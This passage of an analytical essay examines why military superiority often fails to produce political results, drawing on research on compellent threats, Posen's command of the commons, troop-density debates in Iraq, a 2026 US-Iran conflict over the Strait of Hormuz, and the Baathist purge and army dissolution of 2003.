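Suppose *w* is 20, *t* is 10 and *c* is 20. The challenger should risk the large demand only if it thinks the target is less than 25 per cent likely to be tough. Greater military power lets the challenger do more harm and suffer less. If that doubles *w* and *t* to 40 and 20 and reduces *c* to 5, the threshold rises to 44 per cent. The challenger will then make large demands of many opponents it would once have treated more carefully, and more opponents will refuse.

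Weak targets also become more stubborn if a second dispute may follow. By refusing the first demand, they can appear tough and face a smaller demand next time. To win acceptance of a large demand, the challenger then has to reduce it or find a believable way to promise not to make another.

In Sechser's model, the stronger challenger still does better on average, because its larger gains make up for the additional failures. This holds only if the challenger knows what a war will cost. If *c* in the second example were 60 instead of 5, the correct threshold would be 20 per cent, and a government that used 44 per cent would provoke wars it should have avoided. The quick victories from 1991 to 2001 encouraged this sort of underestimate.

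### What the record of threats can show

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. It counts a threat as successful only if the target complied in full. By that standard, the 1990 threat to Iraq failed, even though the coalition later freed Kuwait by force.

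| Threats | Number | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Challenger had a nuclear advantage | 33 | 18% |
| No nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| No show of force | 48 | 13% |

Challengers that outspent their targets did much worse than those that did not, as Sechser's theory would predict. Most of the threats came from countries other than the United States, which made fewer than Japan, Britain or the Soviet Union. So the pattern is not unique to Washington or to the years after the Cold War, though we can learn little from it about those years in particular.

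The serious objection is that Sechser's data may omit a strong state's easiest victories. A government that knows it would lose may give way after a hint from an ambassador, or avoid the quarrel altogether, so the stronger state never issues an explicit threat for Sechser to count. The governments that receive ultimatums from stronger states are therefore unusually stubborn. The weak states that make threats are also unusual, since few would threaten a stronger neighbour without some special reason to expect success.

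By a rough calculation, about 94 unrecorded successes by stronger challengers would raise their success rate to that of weaker ones, assuming the weaker ones had no unrecorded successes. That is little more than one a year worldwide over 84 years, which is easy to imagine. Sechser himself says his simple comparisons are no substitute for a fuller analysis, and he proposes using the data to study such selection effects.

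The table therefore does not prove that power makes threats fail. The 36 per cent figure is still useful to a government about to issue an ultimatum, because opponents willing to yield without one have already done so. Against the rest, a military advantage has usually not been enough.

Counts of American threats give a similar picture but use different rules. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports that 15 prominent cases studied by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin included no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival and War* (2015) examines 30 crises between the United States and weaker states up to 2003. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them and failed about half the time. Haun includes limited uses of force as well as threats, so his success rate should be higher than one based on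 threats alone.

Historical cases rarely show what a target was afraid of, so Cebul and colleagues ran an experiment. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China was demanding recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied whether China was militarily stronger in the region, and whether it had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or later pressed for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable but its promise of peaceful relations less believable. They found the promise more believable when China had kept the earlier agreement, and they were readier to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

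The experiment supports the claim that a state's power makes its assurances less credible, but it put members of the public in the position of a superpower under pressure. A dictator who could lose his life might reason differently.

Cebul and colleagues also disagree with Sechser about why targets refuse. Sechser thinks targets resist to discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a target refuses because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has. Their account does not depend on the assumption that losing a war would deter the winner from making more demands.

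### Force that is too cheap to convince

*Cheap Threats* (2016), by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, argues that American threats often fail because the United States can use force with relatively little sacrifice. It relies on volunteers, contractors, allies, drones and precise air strikes, and it borrows to pay for wars. An opponent can infer a government's determination from a threat only if a less determined government would have hesitated to make it. If a few air strikes require little sacrifice from the United States, threatening them does not show that it cares enough to keep fighting until it wins.

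*Cheap Threats Has Arrived* (2016), an announcement of the book *Cheap Threats*, says that the United States always carries out its compellent threats. Opponents expect it to attack but doubt that it will persist. In the case studies of Iraq and Libya, the leaders of both countries thought the Americans might "drop a few bombs and go home".

Pfundstein Chamberlain's theory implies that American threats worked better when wars were more expensive. She found that they succeeded in 55 per cent of Cold War cases and 25 per cent of later ones. But Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of her book, points out that she had only eleven Cold War cases and eight later ones. He also disputes three of the earlier successes:

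- **China, 1953:** there is no evidence that a rumoured nuclear ultimatum over Korea ever reached Beijing.
- **Syria, 1970:** Jordanian resistance and mechanical breakdowns stopped the Syrian tanks in Jordan, and the American fleet was there to deter the Soviet Union.
- **North Vietnam, 1972:** after heavy American bombing, Hanoi signed almost the same agreement that it had accepted three months earlier.

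If these three cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent and the difference disappears. Sechser admits that all three are ambiguous, but a strong pattern should not depend on them.

He also argues that war is "not cheap enough" to remove doubts about American staying power, because although air strikes cost little, the long ground campaigns that might overcome a stubborn opponent are still expensive. In 2011, for instance, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya. Opponents could tell from such precautions how much the United States was willing to sacrifice.

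Sechser's argument is stronger. Both writers agree that weak states expected limited attacks, but the burden of occupying a country explains that expectation more simply than the ease of bombing one. Pfundstein Chamberlain is still right that fighting in ways meant to spare American soldiers can make a threat less frightening. She suggests bringing back conscription and paying for wars out of current revenue, which would make American threats more burdensome to carry out and their failures more painful.

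### Demands that leave nothing to gain

Haun argues that these threats fail because the United States often asks for too much. A weak state may give up a policy or disputed land to survive, but if the demand itself threatens its survival, it resists for as long as it has the means.

In the invented example, the target might lose 50 by meeting a demand of this sort but only 45 by going to war. It would then fight even if it were certain that no other demand would follow. Haun's account therefore implies that a government demanding surrender has to demand something else or prepare to fight, while Sechser's implies that a government whose opponents fear further demands should find ways to bind itself not to make them.

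This explanation is the most convincing of the three when the demand is for a government's removal, though some rulers have left even then. Sechser's dataset lists the American threats that helped remove the Trujillo regime from the Dominican Republic in 1961 as successes, along with a 1990s threat to Haiti, where a military junta left power as American troops were on their way. A ruler who can leave with his life and money may value his own safety above his regime.

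Haun's account is harder to test when the demand is more limited. Leaving Kuwait in 1990 would not obviously have destroyed Saddam's government, although he may have feared that a humiliating retreat would encourage his enemies at home. Almost any concession can look dangerous to a dictator, so without evidence of what he feared at the time, it is too easy to infer from his refusal that the demand threatened his survival.

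### Saddam's choices in 2002–03

Before the invasion, Saddam gave in to Bush's threats and let the inspectors back into Iraq. But he failed to convince Washington that he had disarmed, and in March 2003 he refused to comply with the American demand that he leave the country.

The lack of a believable assurance seems to help explain why American threats failed during the months of inspections. Sanctions had continued long after Iraq destroyed its weapons, and removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. During the inspections of the 1990s, Tariq Aziz complained that however much Iraq did, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Cebul and colleagues quote the remark, along with Robert Jervis's judgement that the Bush administration undercut its own threats by refusing to promise that a disarmed Saddam could stay in power. Muammar Gaddafi asked for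 and received such a promise before he gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003.

With the same invented numbers, suppose that refusing makes war certain, with a loss of 45, while conceding means a loss of 10 and still leaves some chance of the same war. A ruler then has reason to concede only if he thinks the chance of war is below 78 per cent. This reasoning is closer to the argument of Cebul and colleagues than to Sechser's original one, because Saddam could hardly hope to improve his reputation in a war that would end his rule.

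However, there is evidence that Saddam Hussein did not expect an invasion. Pfundstein Chamberlain finds that he anticipated limited force, and the four days of bombing in 1998 were a recent precedent for that. David Lake concludes that he counted on other powers to restrain the United States. The army waiting in Kuwait was an expensive signal, but it seems to have changed his expectations less than it should have. This evidence is difficult to reconcile with the idea that he thought an invasion was coming whatever he did. He may have changed his mind, or hoped for the milder outcome while fearing the worse one.

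Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who has studied Iraqi records, argues in "Cheater's Dilemma" (2020) that Saddam's government struggled over how much of its past cheating to reveal. A full confession might have brought relief from sanctions, but it would also have proved that Iraq had lied and could have led to more punishment. After years of concealment, the government also had trouble getting its own officials to cooperate with inspectors. In her account, Iraq's failure to comply looks less like deliberate resistance than it does in the popular account, which holds that Saddam wanted others to think he might still have the weapons in order to deter Iran.

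Her argument, like Sechser's, includes the fear of what would follow a concession, but it adds a difficulty that all three theories leave out because they assume a target can comply if it wants to. Iraq could not hand over weapons it no longer had, and its record of deception made its denials worthless. Even if Washington had offered a generous assurance, Iraq would still have needed an agreed way to prove that it had disarmed.

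Haun's explanation fits the last days before the invasion best. Bush's final ultimatum left Saddam no way to disarm and remain in power. Exile might have saved his life, but he would have had to trust foreign governments to protect him once he had no army. Leaving might not have prevented the invasion either, since some scholars believe Bush meant to send in American troops regardless.

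## Why battlefield dominance did not give control

American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks, and President Bush announced the end of major combat operations on 1 May 2003. By September, more Americans had died in Iraq since that announcement than during the overthrow of Saddam Hussein, according to a Brookings survey from later that year. Insurgents were ambushing more supply convoys and planting more roadside bombs. The Americans were still far better armed than anyone else in the country, but much of their equipment was of little use against an enemy they could not find.

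### The commons and the contested zone

In *Command of the Commons* (2003), the political scientist Barry Posen separated the places where nobody could seriously challenge American forces from the places where a weaker enemy could still hurt them. The first group, which he called the commons, consists of the sea, space and the air above 15,000 feet. That air legally belongs to the countries beneath it, but few could keep American aircraft out. Other states could still use the commons in peacetime. By "command" Posen meant that the United States got far more military use out of the commons than anyone else, could credibly threaten to shut others out, and would defeat any challenger there so thoroughly that it could not try again for a very long time.

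Command of the commons let the United States wage war at short notice in places where it had few permanent forces, such as Afghanistan in 2001. It was also hard to copy, because a new American attack submarine cost more than $2 billion and an aircraft carrier $5 billion, and only five countries could build nuclear submarines.

Posen's contested zone covers the air below 15,000 feet, the waters within several hundred kilometres of a hostile shore, and the land. Local fighters there usually care more about the outcome than Americans do, so they will accept heavier losses. They have plenty of young men and know the ground, which they are often defending. Many have studied how American forces fight. Their weapons are also cheap, because close combat takes rifles, mortars, rockets and mines, which were left over in vast numbers from the Cold War.

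In Kosovo in 1999, Serbian crews switched on their radars only when they needed them. NATO could not destroy most of their mobile missiles, so it repeatedly had to assemble scarce jamming aircraft. Light anti-aircraft guns kept NATO pilots above 15,000 feet, where they had trouble telling tanks from decoys and did little damage to the Serbian army in Kosovo. Posen thinks Slobodan Milošević gave way because NATO could also destroy bridges and power stations, which nobody can move or easily hide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a lookout with a mobile phone watched American attack helicopters take off and warned gunners on their route, who damaged 27 of the 35 helicopters and brought one down. In the Shah-e-Kot valley in Afghanistan in March 2002, American surveillance probably found no more than half of the enemy's prepared positions before the fighting started.

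Posen did not expect the United States to lose many of these fights. He thought it could protect allies and punish invaders by operating from the commons, where delay usually worked in its favor. But he thought that under a policy of primacy it would keep sending forces into the contested zone, where losses could become politically hard to bear.

Posen's account does not easily explain the invasion of Iraq itself, since Saddam's army was fighting at home and still collapsed. He blamed years of embargo and bombing, poor tactics, and the regime's failure to prepare Baghdad for a siege. Those are good reasons, but they show that the contested zone only gives a weaker side opportunities. How well it uses them depends on its skill, as Biddle had already argued about the Gulf War. The insurgents who appeared later in 2003 used the same terrain much better than the army had.

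### How many soldiers an occupation needs

Soldiers occupying a country have to live and work in the contested zone. The usual way to estimate how many they need is force density, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. The best-known guideline comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) by James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, which does much of its research for the Pentagon. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that he examined 13 historical cases and concluded that success required 20 per 1,000.

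According to Posen, ordinary policing in the United States takes about two officers per 1,000 people, while Britain had about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 in Northern Ireland at the height of the Troubles. Quinlivan applied his guideline to Iraq in a 2003 update, quoted on the weblog OxBlog (2003). For a population of nearly 25 million, the guideline implied a need for 500,000 foreign troops.

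| Force in Iraq | Personnel | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Quinlivan's guideline | 500,000 | 20 |
| Foreign troops, higher figure | 175,000 | 7 |
| Foreign troops, lower figure | 150,000 | 6 |
| US combat troops, early 2007 | About 60,000 | 2.4 |
| Pentagon's pre-war assumption for autumn 2003 | 35,000 | 1.4 |

The last figure comes from *Revisions in Need of Revising* (Hendrickson and Tucker, 2005), which contrasts it with the 150,000 Americans in Iraq for the elections of January 2005. The planners were counting on 1.4 soldiers for every 1,000 Iraqis, which is fewer than the number of police officers per 1,000 residents in an American city. That could have worked only if Iraq's own police and army had kept order, but the occupation authority dissolved the army in May 2003.

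NATO had come much closer to the guideline in the Balkans. Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003) puts the initial force in Kosovo at nearly 50,000, in a province about one-fortieth the size of Iraq. Quinlivan calculated that this was somewhat more than 20 troops per 1,000 residents.

The table suggests that Eric Shinseki's pre-war estimate of several hundred thousand troops was more accurate than the Pentagon's. But the United States might not have been able to meet the guideline at all, because soldiers need time at home between tours. Quinlivan calculated that keeping 500,000 in Iraq on a two-year cycle would take a pool of 2.5 million, and called such numbers "clearly not feasible". The entire American military had about 1.4 million people on active duty. If 20 per 1,000 was necessary, a somewhat larger force in 2003 would not have been enough, and only Iraqis could have made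 up the difference.

There is good reason to doubt that ratio was necessary. The foreword to John McGrath's *Troop Density*, an Army historian's study of seven military operations, says the figure rests on questionable assumptions. McGrath's own estimate was about 13 per 1,000.

Jeffrey Friedman ran a larger test in "Manpower and Counterinsurgency" (2011), using 171 campaigns since the First World War. A threshold should have produced a sharp rise in the success rate, but Friedman found none at 20 per 1,000 or any other density. Larger forces did somewhat better on average, but many well-manned campaigns failed and many thinly manned ones succeeded.

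Comparing soldiers with insurgents instead of inhabitants does not give a usable rule either. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a study of 34 conflicts that Andrew Hossack led for the British defence ministry. Governments that outnumbered insurgents by ten to one won 47 per cent of the time, and those that outnumbered them by a hundred to one won only 77 per cent of the time. Against 20,000 insurgents, moving from the lower ratio to the higher would take another 1.8 million soldiers.

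These weak relationships probably understate how much troop numbers matter, because governments send more troops to the worst insurgencies. According to an analysis published by the U.S. Army, force levels also often keep rising after an insurgency has mostly been defeated, so a war's peak figure may be a poor guide to what won it. Friedman's result is a reason to distrust any particular threshold, but it does not show that 35,000 soldiers could have policed Iraq.

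National averages also do not show what the soldiers are doing. Only about 60,000 of the Americans in Iraq in early 2007 were combat troops. If a third of them were off base at any moment, there was one soldier off base for every 1,250 Iraqis. The total force, including Iraqi soldiers and police, did reach about 20 per 1,000 people at the peak of the surge, and violence then fell sharply. But many Sunni fighters changed sides in the same period, so the surge does not settle the argument over the guideline.

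### Finding the insurgents

Iraqi insurgents rarely tried to hold ground against American units. They wore civilian clothes, lived among civilians and hid their weapons between attacks. Their most effective weapon was the roadside bomb, which they often made from artillery shells taken from Saddam's unguarded depots. A small team could bury one at night and set it off from a distance when a convoy passed. The Americans had to supply dozens of bases by road, so the insurgents always had convoys to attack.

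American engineers responded to roadside bombs with heavier armour and jammers that blocked radio signals. The bomb-makers switched to buried wires and pressure plates, or built charges that could penetrate the armour. Roadside bombs became the largest single cause of American combat deaths in Iraq. The equipment saved lives, but it did not help soldiers identify who had planted the bombs.

Neighbours often knew who the insurgents were. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one man in fifty in a district is an insurgent. If soldiers detain 100 men at random, they will catch about two insurgents and give 98 innocent men and their families a grievance. If they act only on tips, and half the tips are right, they can catch two insurgents by detaining four men. A large sweep can therefore do more for the insurgents' recruiting than for security, and a police officer with good local information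 may be more useful than a tank.

People who inform on insurgents risk their lives. They are more likely to do it if they expect the soldiers to be there the next week, can pass on information secretly, and want the government to win. Too few troops can make all of this harder, because a unit that clears a neighbourhood and moves on leaves its informants behind. This is probably the best argument for larger forces, but it depends on soldiers staying in the right places, which national troop density does not measure.

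In "Who Takes the Blame?" (2012), Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro used records of violence across Iraq from 2004 to 2009 to compare how insurgent attacks in a district changed after each side killed civilians there. Attacks tended to rise after coalition forces killed civilians and to fall after insurgents did. Their explanation is that civilians punished the side that had harmed them, either by giving its enemies more help or by withholding information from it.

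The reaction varied with local politics. Civilian deaths caused by insurgents did not reduce attacks in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, and deaths caused by the coalition did not increase attacks in mixed areas. Condra and Shapiro could not observe the tips. Anger or revenge might explain some of the rise in attacks after coalition killings, but the fall after insurgent killings is harder to explain unless civilians were giving information to the coalition.

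### Armies that stay in their vehicles

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson thought modern armies had made themselves worse at gathering this kind of information. In "Rage Against the Machines" (2009), they studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Governments and occupiers won 81 per cent of those before the First World War and 40 per cent of those afterwards, even though their weapons had improved enormously.

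A nineteenth-century army bought or seized much of its food locally and moved on foot or horseback, so its soldiers dealt with the population every day. A mechanised army brings its fuel and food from far away, lives on large bases and crosses the country in vehicles. It has more firepower but less contact with civilians, and its supply convoys are vulnerable to attack. Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation mainly by the number of motor vehicles relative to soldiers. They found that more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Foreign occupiers were also more likely to lose, as were governments whose opponents had outside support.

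"Rage Against the Machines", a 2009 paper by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, compares two American divisions that served in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division, a heavily mechanised force, operated around Tikrit. The 101st Airborne Division, based around Mosul, had far fewer vehicles and patrolled more on foot. In their account, the 101st learned more from residents and used force more selectively, and its area was calmer.

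The country, army and year are the same in this comparison, but much else differed. Tikrit was Saddam's home region and lost more than most places when he fell. The commanders also had different ideas about how to treat Iraqis. The calm around Mosul did not last. A much smaller force replaced the 101st in early 2004, and that November insurgents overran most of the city's police stations.

The historical comparison also has other possible explanations. After the First World War, nationalism spread through the colonies, insurgents got better weapons and foreign sponsors, and governments found it harder to massacre or starve a rebellious population without an outcry. Lyall and Wilson allowed for some of these changes in their statistics, but mechanisation rose over the same decades, so its effect is hard to separate from the others. Their argument about how vehicles cut soldiers off from civilians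 is persuasive, but it is less certain that vehicles were the main reason armies started losing.

### Aims that need the other side's cooperation

Patricia Sullivan's explanation covers all interventions, whether or not they face an insurgency. In "War Aims and War Outcomes" (2007), she distinguished aims that a state can achieve by force alone from aims that require the target to comply. An army can seize territory or destroy a government without the enemy's consent, but people must choose to obey a new government, and a state must choose to stop supporting rebels next door.

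In her theory, a government goes to war if it expects its losses to stay below what it will tolerate, and it gives up if they exceed that limit. When it can win by force alone, it can estimate its losses fairly well by comparing the two armies. When it needs the other side to comply, its losses depend on how much suffering that side will accept, which is much harder to know in advance. The theory therefore predicts that strong states will more often misjudge, and later abandon, wars that require compliance.

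Sullivan tested the theory on 122 military interventions since 1945 by the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, Britain, France and China. She recorded each intervener's main political aim, how far that aim depended on the target's compliance, and whether the intervener achieved it. The more an aim depended on compliance, the less likely the intervener was to succeed, even though it nearly always had the stronger military.

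The invasion of Iraq had both kinds of aim. Overthrowing Saddam required only force. The United States also wanted a stable and friendly government, which required millions of Iraqis to accept it and armed groups to stop fighting it. Sullivan's categories are less clear-cut than this example suggests. An army can often make non-compliance so painful that people give in, and a scholar who already knows how a war ended may find it easy to classify the failed aim as the one that needed cooperation.

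RAND's *Characteristics of Successful U.S. Military Interventions* (Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues, 2019) is a useful check on this pessimism. It coded how far 145 American ground, air and naval interventions from 1898 to 2016 met their political objectives, and combined statistical analysis with case studies. The study judged that the United States fully succeeded about 63 per cent of the time and failed outright about 8 per cent of the time, with partial success in the rest.

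American interventions have mostly succeeded, but the success rate fell in later decades, which the RAND researchers connect with more ambitious objectives. More ground troops helped when the task was to defeat or deter an enemy, but did not reliably help with other tasks. The sample includes many small operations, such as shows of force and evacuations, in which the United States had modest aims. The overall success rate therefore does not show the odds of remaking a country of 25 million people, and a government that cites it to justify such a project is relying on successes at easier tasks.

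### The war with Iran as a test without occupation

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. They sent no army to occupy the country, so the problems of force density and local informants hardly arose. If occupation had been the only obstacle to turning military superiority into political results, this war should have gone much better than the one in Iraq.

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Over the following weeks, aircraft attacked air defences, missile bases, arms factories and the navy, and American commanders said they had sunk most of Iran's larger warships. Outsiders cannot easily check such claims during a war, and NATO had to reduce its count of destroyed Serbian vehicles after the fighting in 1999. Still, Iran could not protect its airspace, and nobody disputes that its losses were heavy. But its government survived and still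 had the weapons to threaten shipping.

#### How Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, previously carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. Iran did not need large warships to close it. It laid mines and attacked merchant ships. *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Iran also demanded that vessels follow a designated route and coordinate their passage with its armed forces.

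Posen had described this danger in 2003. In 1988 an Iranian mine of First World War design, worth about $1,500, nearly sank an American frigate. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi mines badly damaged two American warships. In 2003 American, British and Australian mine-hunters took nearly a week to clear eleven mines from the channel to an Iraqi port, even though nobody was shooting at them. Posen thought clearing mines within range of shore-based missiles might be impossible, and that the Persian Gulf's narrow waters suited the defender. He expected the US Navy to beat a competent coastal defence after some delay and perhaps serious losses. He named Iran as a country that might have such a defence within a decade.

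Attacks on a few ships can deter many others. The maritime trade tracker Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart, in *Пробив* (2026), repeated an estimate that traffic in the week to 18 November was about 65 per cent below its pre-war level. If about 130 ships a day passed before the war, a fall of that size would have left roughly 1,200 passages in those 27 days, or one attack for every 65. This calculation is rough, and some of the attacked ships may not have been in transit. Still, few shipowners would accept a risk close to that for a crew and a cargo worth tens of millions of dollars.

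The White House and the American military say that the shipping lanes are safe and open and that oil exports from the Gulf have recovered. This claim and the low traffic estimate could both be partly true, since a few large tankers under escort can carry a lot of oil. Iran's reports also deserve caution, because the Revolutionary Guards, its main ideological military force, announce almost daily that ships have hit mines, and CBS News notes that they rarely offer evidence.

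#### The blockade and the failed ceasefires

The United States used its command of the sea to respond to the closure with a blockade of Iranian ports. By 4 December it had redirected 163 vessels. The American military said in November that it had kept Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. The Wall Street Journal estimated that roughly $1 billion of oil had slipped past, according to CBS News. So each side could badly damage the other's trade without being able to make its own safe.

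Diplomats stopped the fighting several times without settling who would control the strait:

- **April:** The two sides agreed to a ceasefire.
- **June:** They signed a memorandum of understanding, which soon fell apart over the strait. After Washington accused Iran of attacking a cargo ship, American forces struck Iran, and Iran attacked American sites in the Gulf.
- **Late June:** An American official told RFE/RL, in *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*, that both sides would stop these attacks, meet again and let ships pass safely.
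- **July:** Oman and Qatar looked for a compromise. Eichner and Ben Ari (2026), in *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*, report that Iran still insisted on a route under its control.
- **August:** The two countries reached another truce. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) observed that two major diplomatic efforts since February had produced pauses but no lasting agreement. By the end of the month, Trump had lost interest in reviving the June deal on its original terms and preferred economic pressure.
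- **September:** The two governments held talks at the United Nations. Through Qatar, Iran proposed a seven-day timetable in which the United States would act first and Iran would then open the strait.

Mediators later shortened the proposed timetable to two days, according to Standart, but the main difficulty was the order of the steps. Iran wanted the blockade lifted, sanctions eased and frozen assets released before it gave up its hold on the strait. If it opened the strait first, it would lose its best means of making the United States keep its commitments. Washington had the same worry about lifting the blockade. Both had seen the June agreement collapse within weeks, so neither had much reason to go first.

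In late November Trump threatened to resume bombing from January 2027 if there was no agreement, and said American forces would sink any Iranian ship that tried to run the blockade, as El Destape's *Trump amenaza con un nuevo bombardeo contra Irán y recrudece el conflicto* reports. On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. Trump had been saying he no longer needed a deal because the blockade was enough. Also on 4 December, he added that it "would make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. Oil still cost over 30 per cent more than before the war.

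#### Two readings of the war

Critics of American power can point out that nine months of war and blockade had not reopened a strait that ships used freely before the war. Rezaei accused Trump of lacking the courage to admit defeat. In June, The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) had already judged that Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee, giving Iran an advantage. Sullivan's distinction fits the critics' reading, because the United States could destroy bases and ships without Iran's consent but could not make the strait safe while Iranian units on the shore were still able and willing to attack.

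Supporters of the war judge it by the damage to Iran. Iran lost its supreme leader, many of its weapons and much of its oil income, and the United States avoided an occupation on the scale of Iraq. In their view, a weakened Iran that can harass tankers is preferable to the stronger Iran of early 2026, and the side that can keep up a blockade gains by waiting. Trump claims he could end the war very quickly if he wanted to. Part of this argument matches Posen's advice to isolate an enemy from the sea and wear it down before fighting it at close range.

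The supporters' case is strongest if the aim was to reduce Iran's ability to harm others, and weaker if it was to change the Iranian government or make it accept American terms. Trump suggested all three aims at different times. Iran also used some of its cheapest weapons to impose costs on the whole world economy, and any estimate of the damage to its power has to account for that. The military damage may also be temporary, since a government that survives can rebuild its forces.

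On the question of control, the evidence up to December 2026 favours the critics. The United States had dominated the air over Iran and the open sea around it but still depended on Iranian decisions to make the strait safe. Whether the war was overreach is less clear, because its costs are still rising and the blockade could yet produce a settlement that Washington considers worth them. The supporters would have a much stronger case if Iran reopened the strait without getting its conditions met.

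## What happened when defeated parties were shut out

In Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, the United States helped the enemies of the old regime form a new government and left the old regime's supporters out. These were dictated settlements, meaning post-war orders that the winner sets without the consent of parties able to disrupt them. Insurgencies followed in both countries, though exclusion was only one possible cause.

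A defeated party that still has weapons, money or followers can compare life under the new order with what it might gain by fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of winning concessions worth 100, and that the party would lose 15 by revolting whether or not it succeeds. Its expected gain is 30 minus 15, or 15. The party has reason to stay quiet if jobs, safety and some influence under the new order are worth 20 to it, but it has reason to fight if it gets none of these.

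The winner can deter a revolt by making it less likely to succeed, but it must then keep soldiers ready for as long as the defeated party can still fight. It can instead give the party something to lose, much as Ikenberry thought a victor could win other states' consent by limiting its own power. Exclusion is therefore most dangerous when the winner cannot suppress the people it excludes. The Allies banned the Nazi Party in 1945 and met little armed resistance, but the German army had surrendered completely and millions of foreign soldiers occupied the country.

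### The purge of the Baath Party

Paul Bremer, an American diplomat with no experience of Iraq or of military occupations, reached Baghdad on 12 May 2003 to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government. Four days later he signed his first order, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003). It removed members of the Ba'ath Party's top four ranks from public jobs and banned them from future ones. It also required officials to interview everyone in the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals, and to dismiss any found to be full party members.

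Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, collects several, and Pfiffner's *US Blunders in Iraq* (2010) gives a much higher one.

| Source of the figure | People | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| British officials | Up to 5,000 | Top three ranks, the limit they preferred |
| RAND | 10,000 | People who left office in the first three months |
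| Bremer | About 20,000 | Top four ranks |
| British Cabinet Office | 33,000 | People banned from public office |
| Pfiffner | 85,000–100,000 | Everyone affected, including 40,000 schoolteachers |

Bremer thought the de-Baathification order covered about 20,000 people, or 1 per cent of Baath Party members. British military intelligence had put the membership at 600,000 to 700,000, which would make 20,000 people about 3 per cent. The occupiers did not know how many people they were dismissing, and the Iraq Inquiry could conclude only that the purge affected tens of thousands.

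De-Baathification came from Washington. The National Security Council discussed it on 10 March, before the invasion, and Douglas Feith's office at the Pentagon worked on the plan. Military officers thought it would apply to the Baath Party's top two ranks, perhaps 6,000 people, and George Tenet said the CIA learned of the wider ban only afterwards. Bremer told British diplomats that President Bush and Donald Rumsfeld wanted him to "spread the net widely initially" and make exceptions later.

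General Tommy Franks had told Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, of the opposite approach, which was to keep everyone who was not obviously guilty and dismiss those who later failed vetting. Franks would have left a power-station engineer in his job until someone found evidence against him, while Bremer removed the engineer until someone cleared him. Both methods might eventually have banned the same people, but Bremer's did more immediate damage to public services. Pfiffner reports that the health ministry lost a third of its staff and eight of its twelve most senior officials.

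### The end of the Iraqi army

On 23 May Bremer signed Order 2, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), which abolished the defence ministry, the armed forces, the intelligence services and Saddam's paramilitary groups. Four days earlier he had told Rumsfeld in a memorandum that the defence ministry alone had about 400,000 employees. Pfiffner's figures add up to 720,000 people, but they include 285,000 from the interior ministry, which Bremer kept because it ran the police.

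On 12 March the National Security Council had agreed to keep the army and use it for security. It is less clear how that policy changed than how the purge began. The Coalition Provisional Authority's draft *Proclamation on Dissolved Institutions* (2003), dated 10 May, already provided for abolishing the defence ministry two days before Bremer arrived. Bremer told Bush of the plan on 22 May, in a letter and a video conference, and took the lack of any objection as approval.

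Colin Powell was out of town and knew nothing about the decision to disband Iraq's army. Condoleezza Rice told him that she was surprised too. The commander of ground forces in Iraq denied seeing the order, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs said nobody had asked the chiefs for advice. Bush later told a biographer that the policy had been to keep the army intact, but that it "didn't happen". Bremer maintained in *How I Didn't Dismantle Iraq's Army* that top officials had considered the decision thoroughly.

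Pfiffner suspects that Dick Cheney made the decision, partly because Cheney's staff were unusually good at keeping quiet, but that is weak evidence. The documents better support the simpler account that Bremer and the Pentagon's civilian leaders prepared the order and Bush allowed it without hearing from the people most likely to object.

Bremer warned in his memorandum that cutting off all military pensioners could cause serious discontent, more terrorism and much more crime, so he proposed to continue most pensions and give dismissed employees a final payment of about a month's salary. But under the order, officers from colonel upwards were presumed to be senior party members and got nothing unless they could prove otherwise, so the men best able to organise a revolt had the least to lose by joining one.

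### How far the orders fed the insurgency

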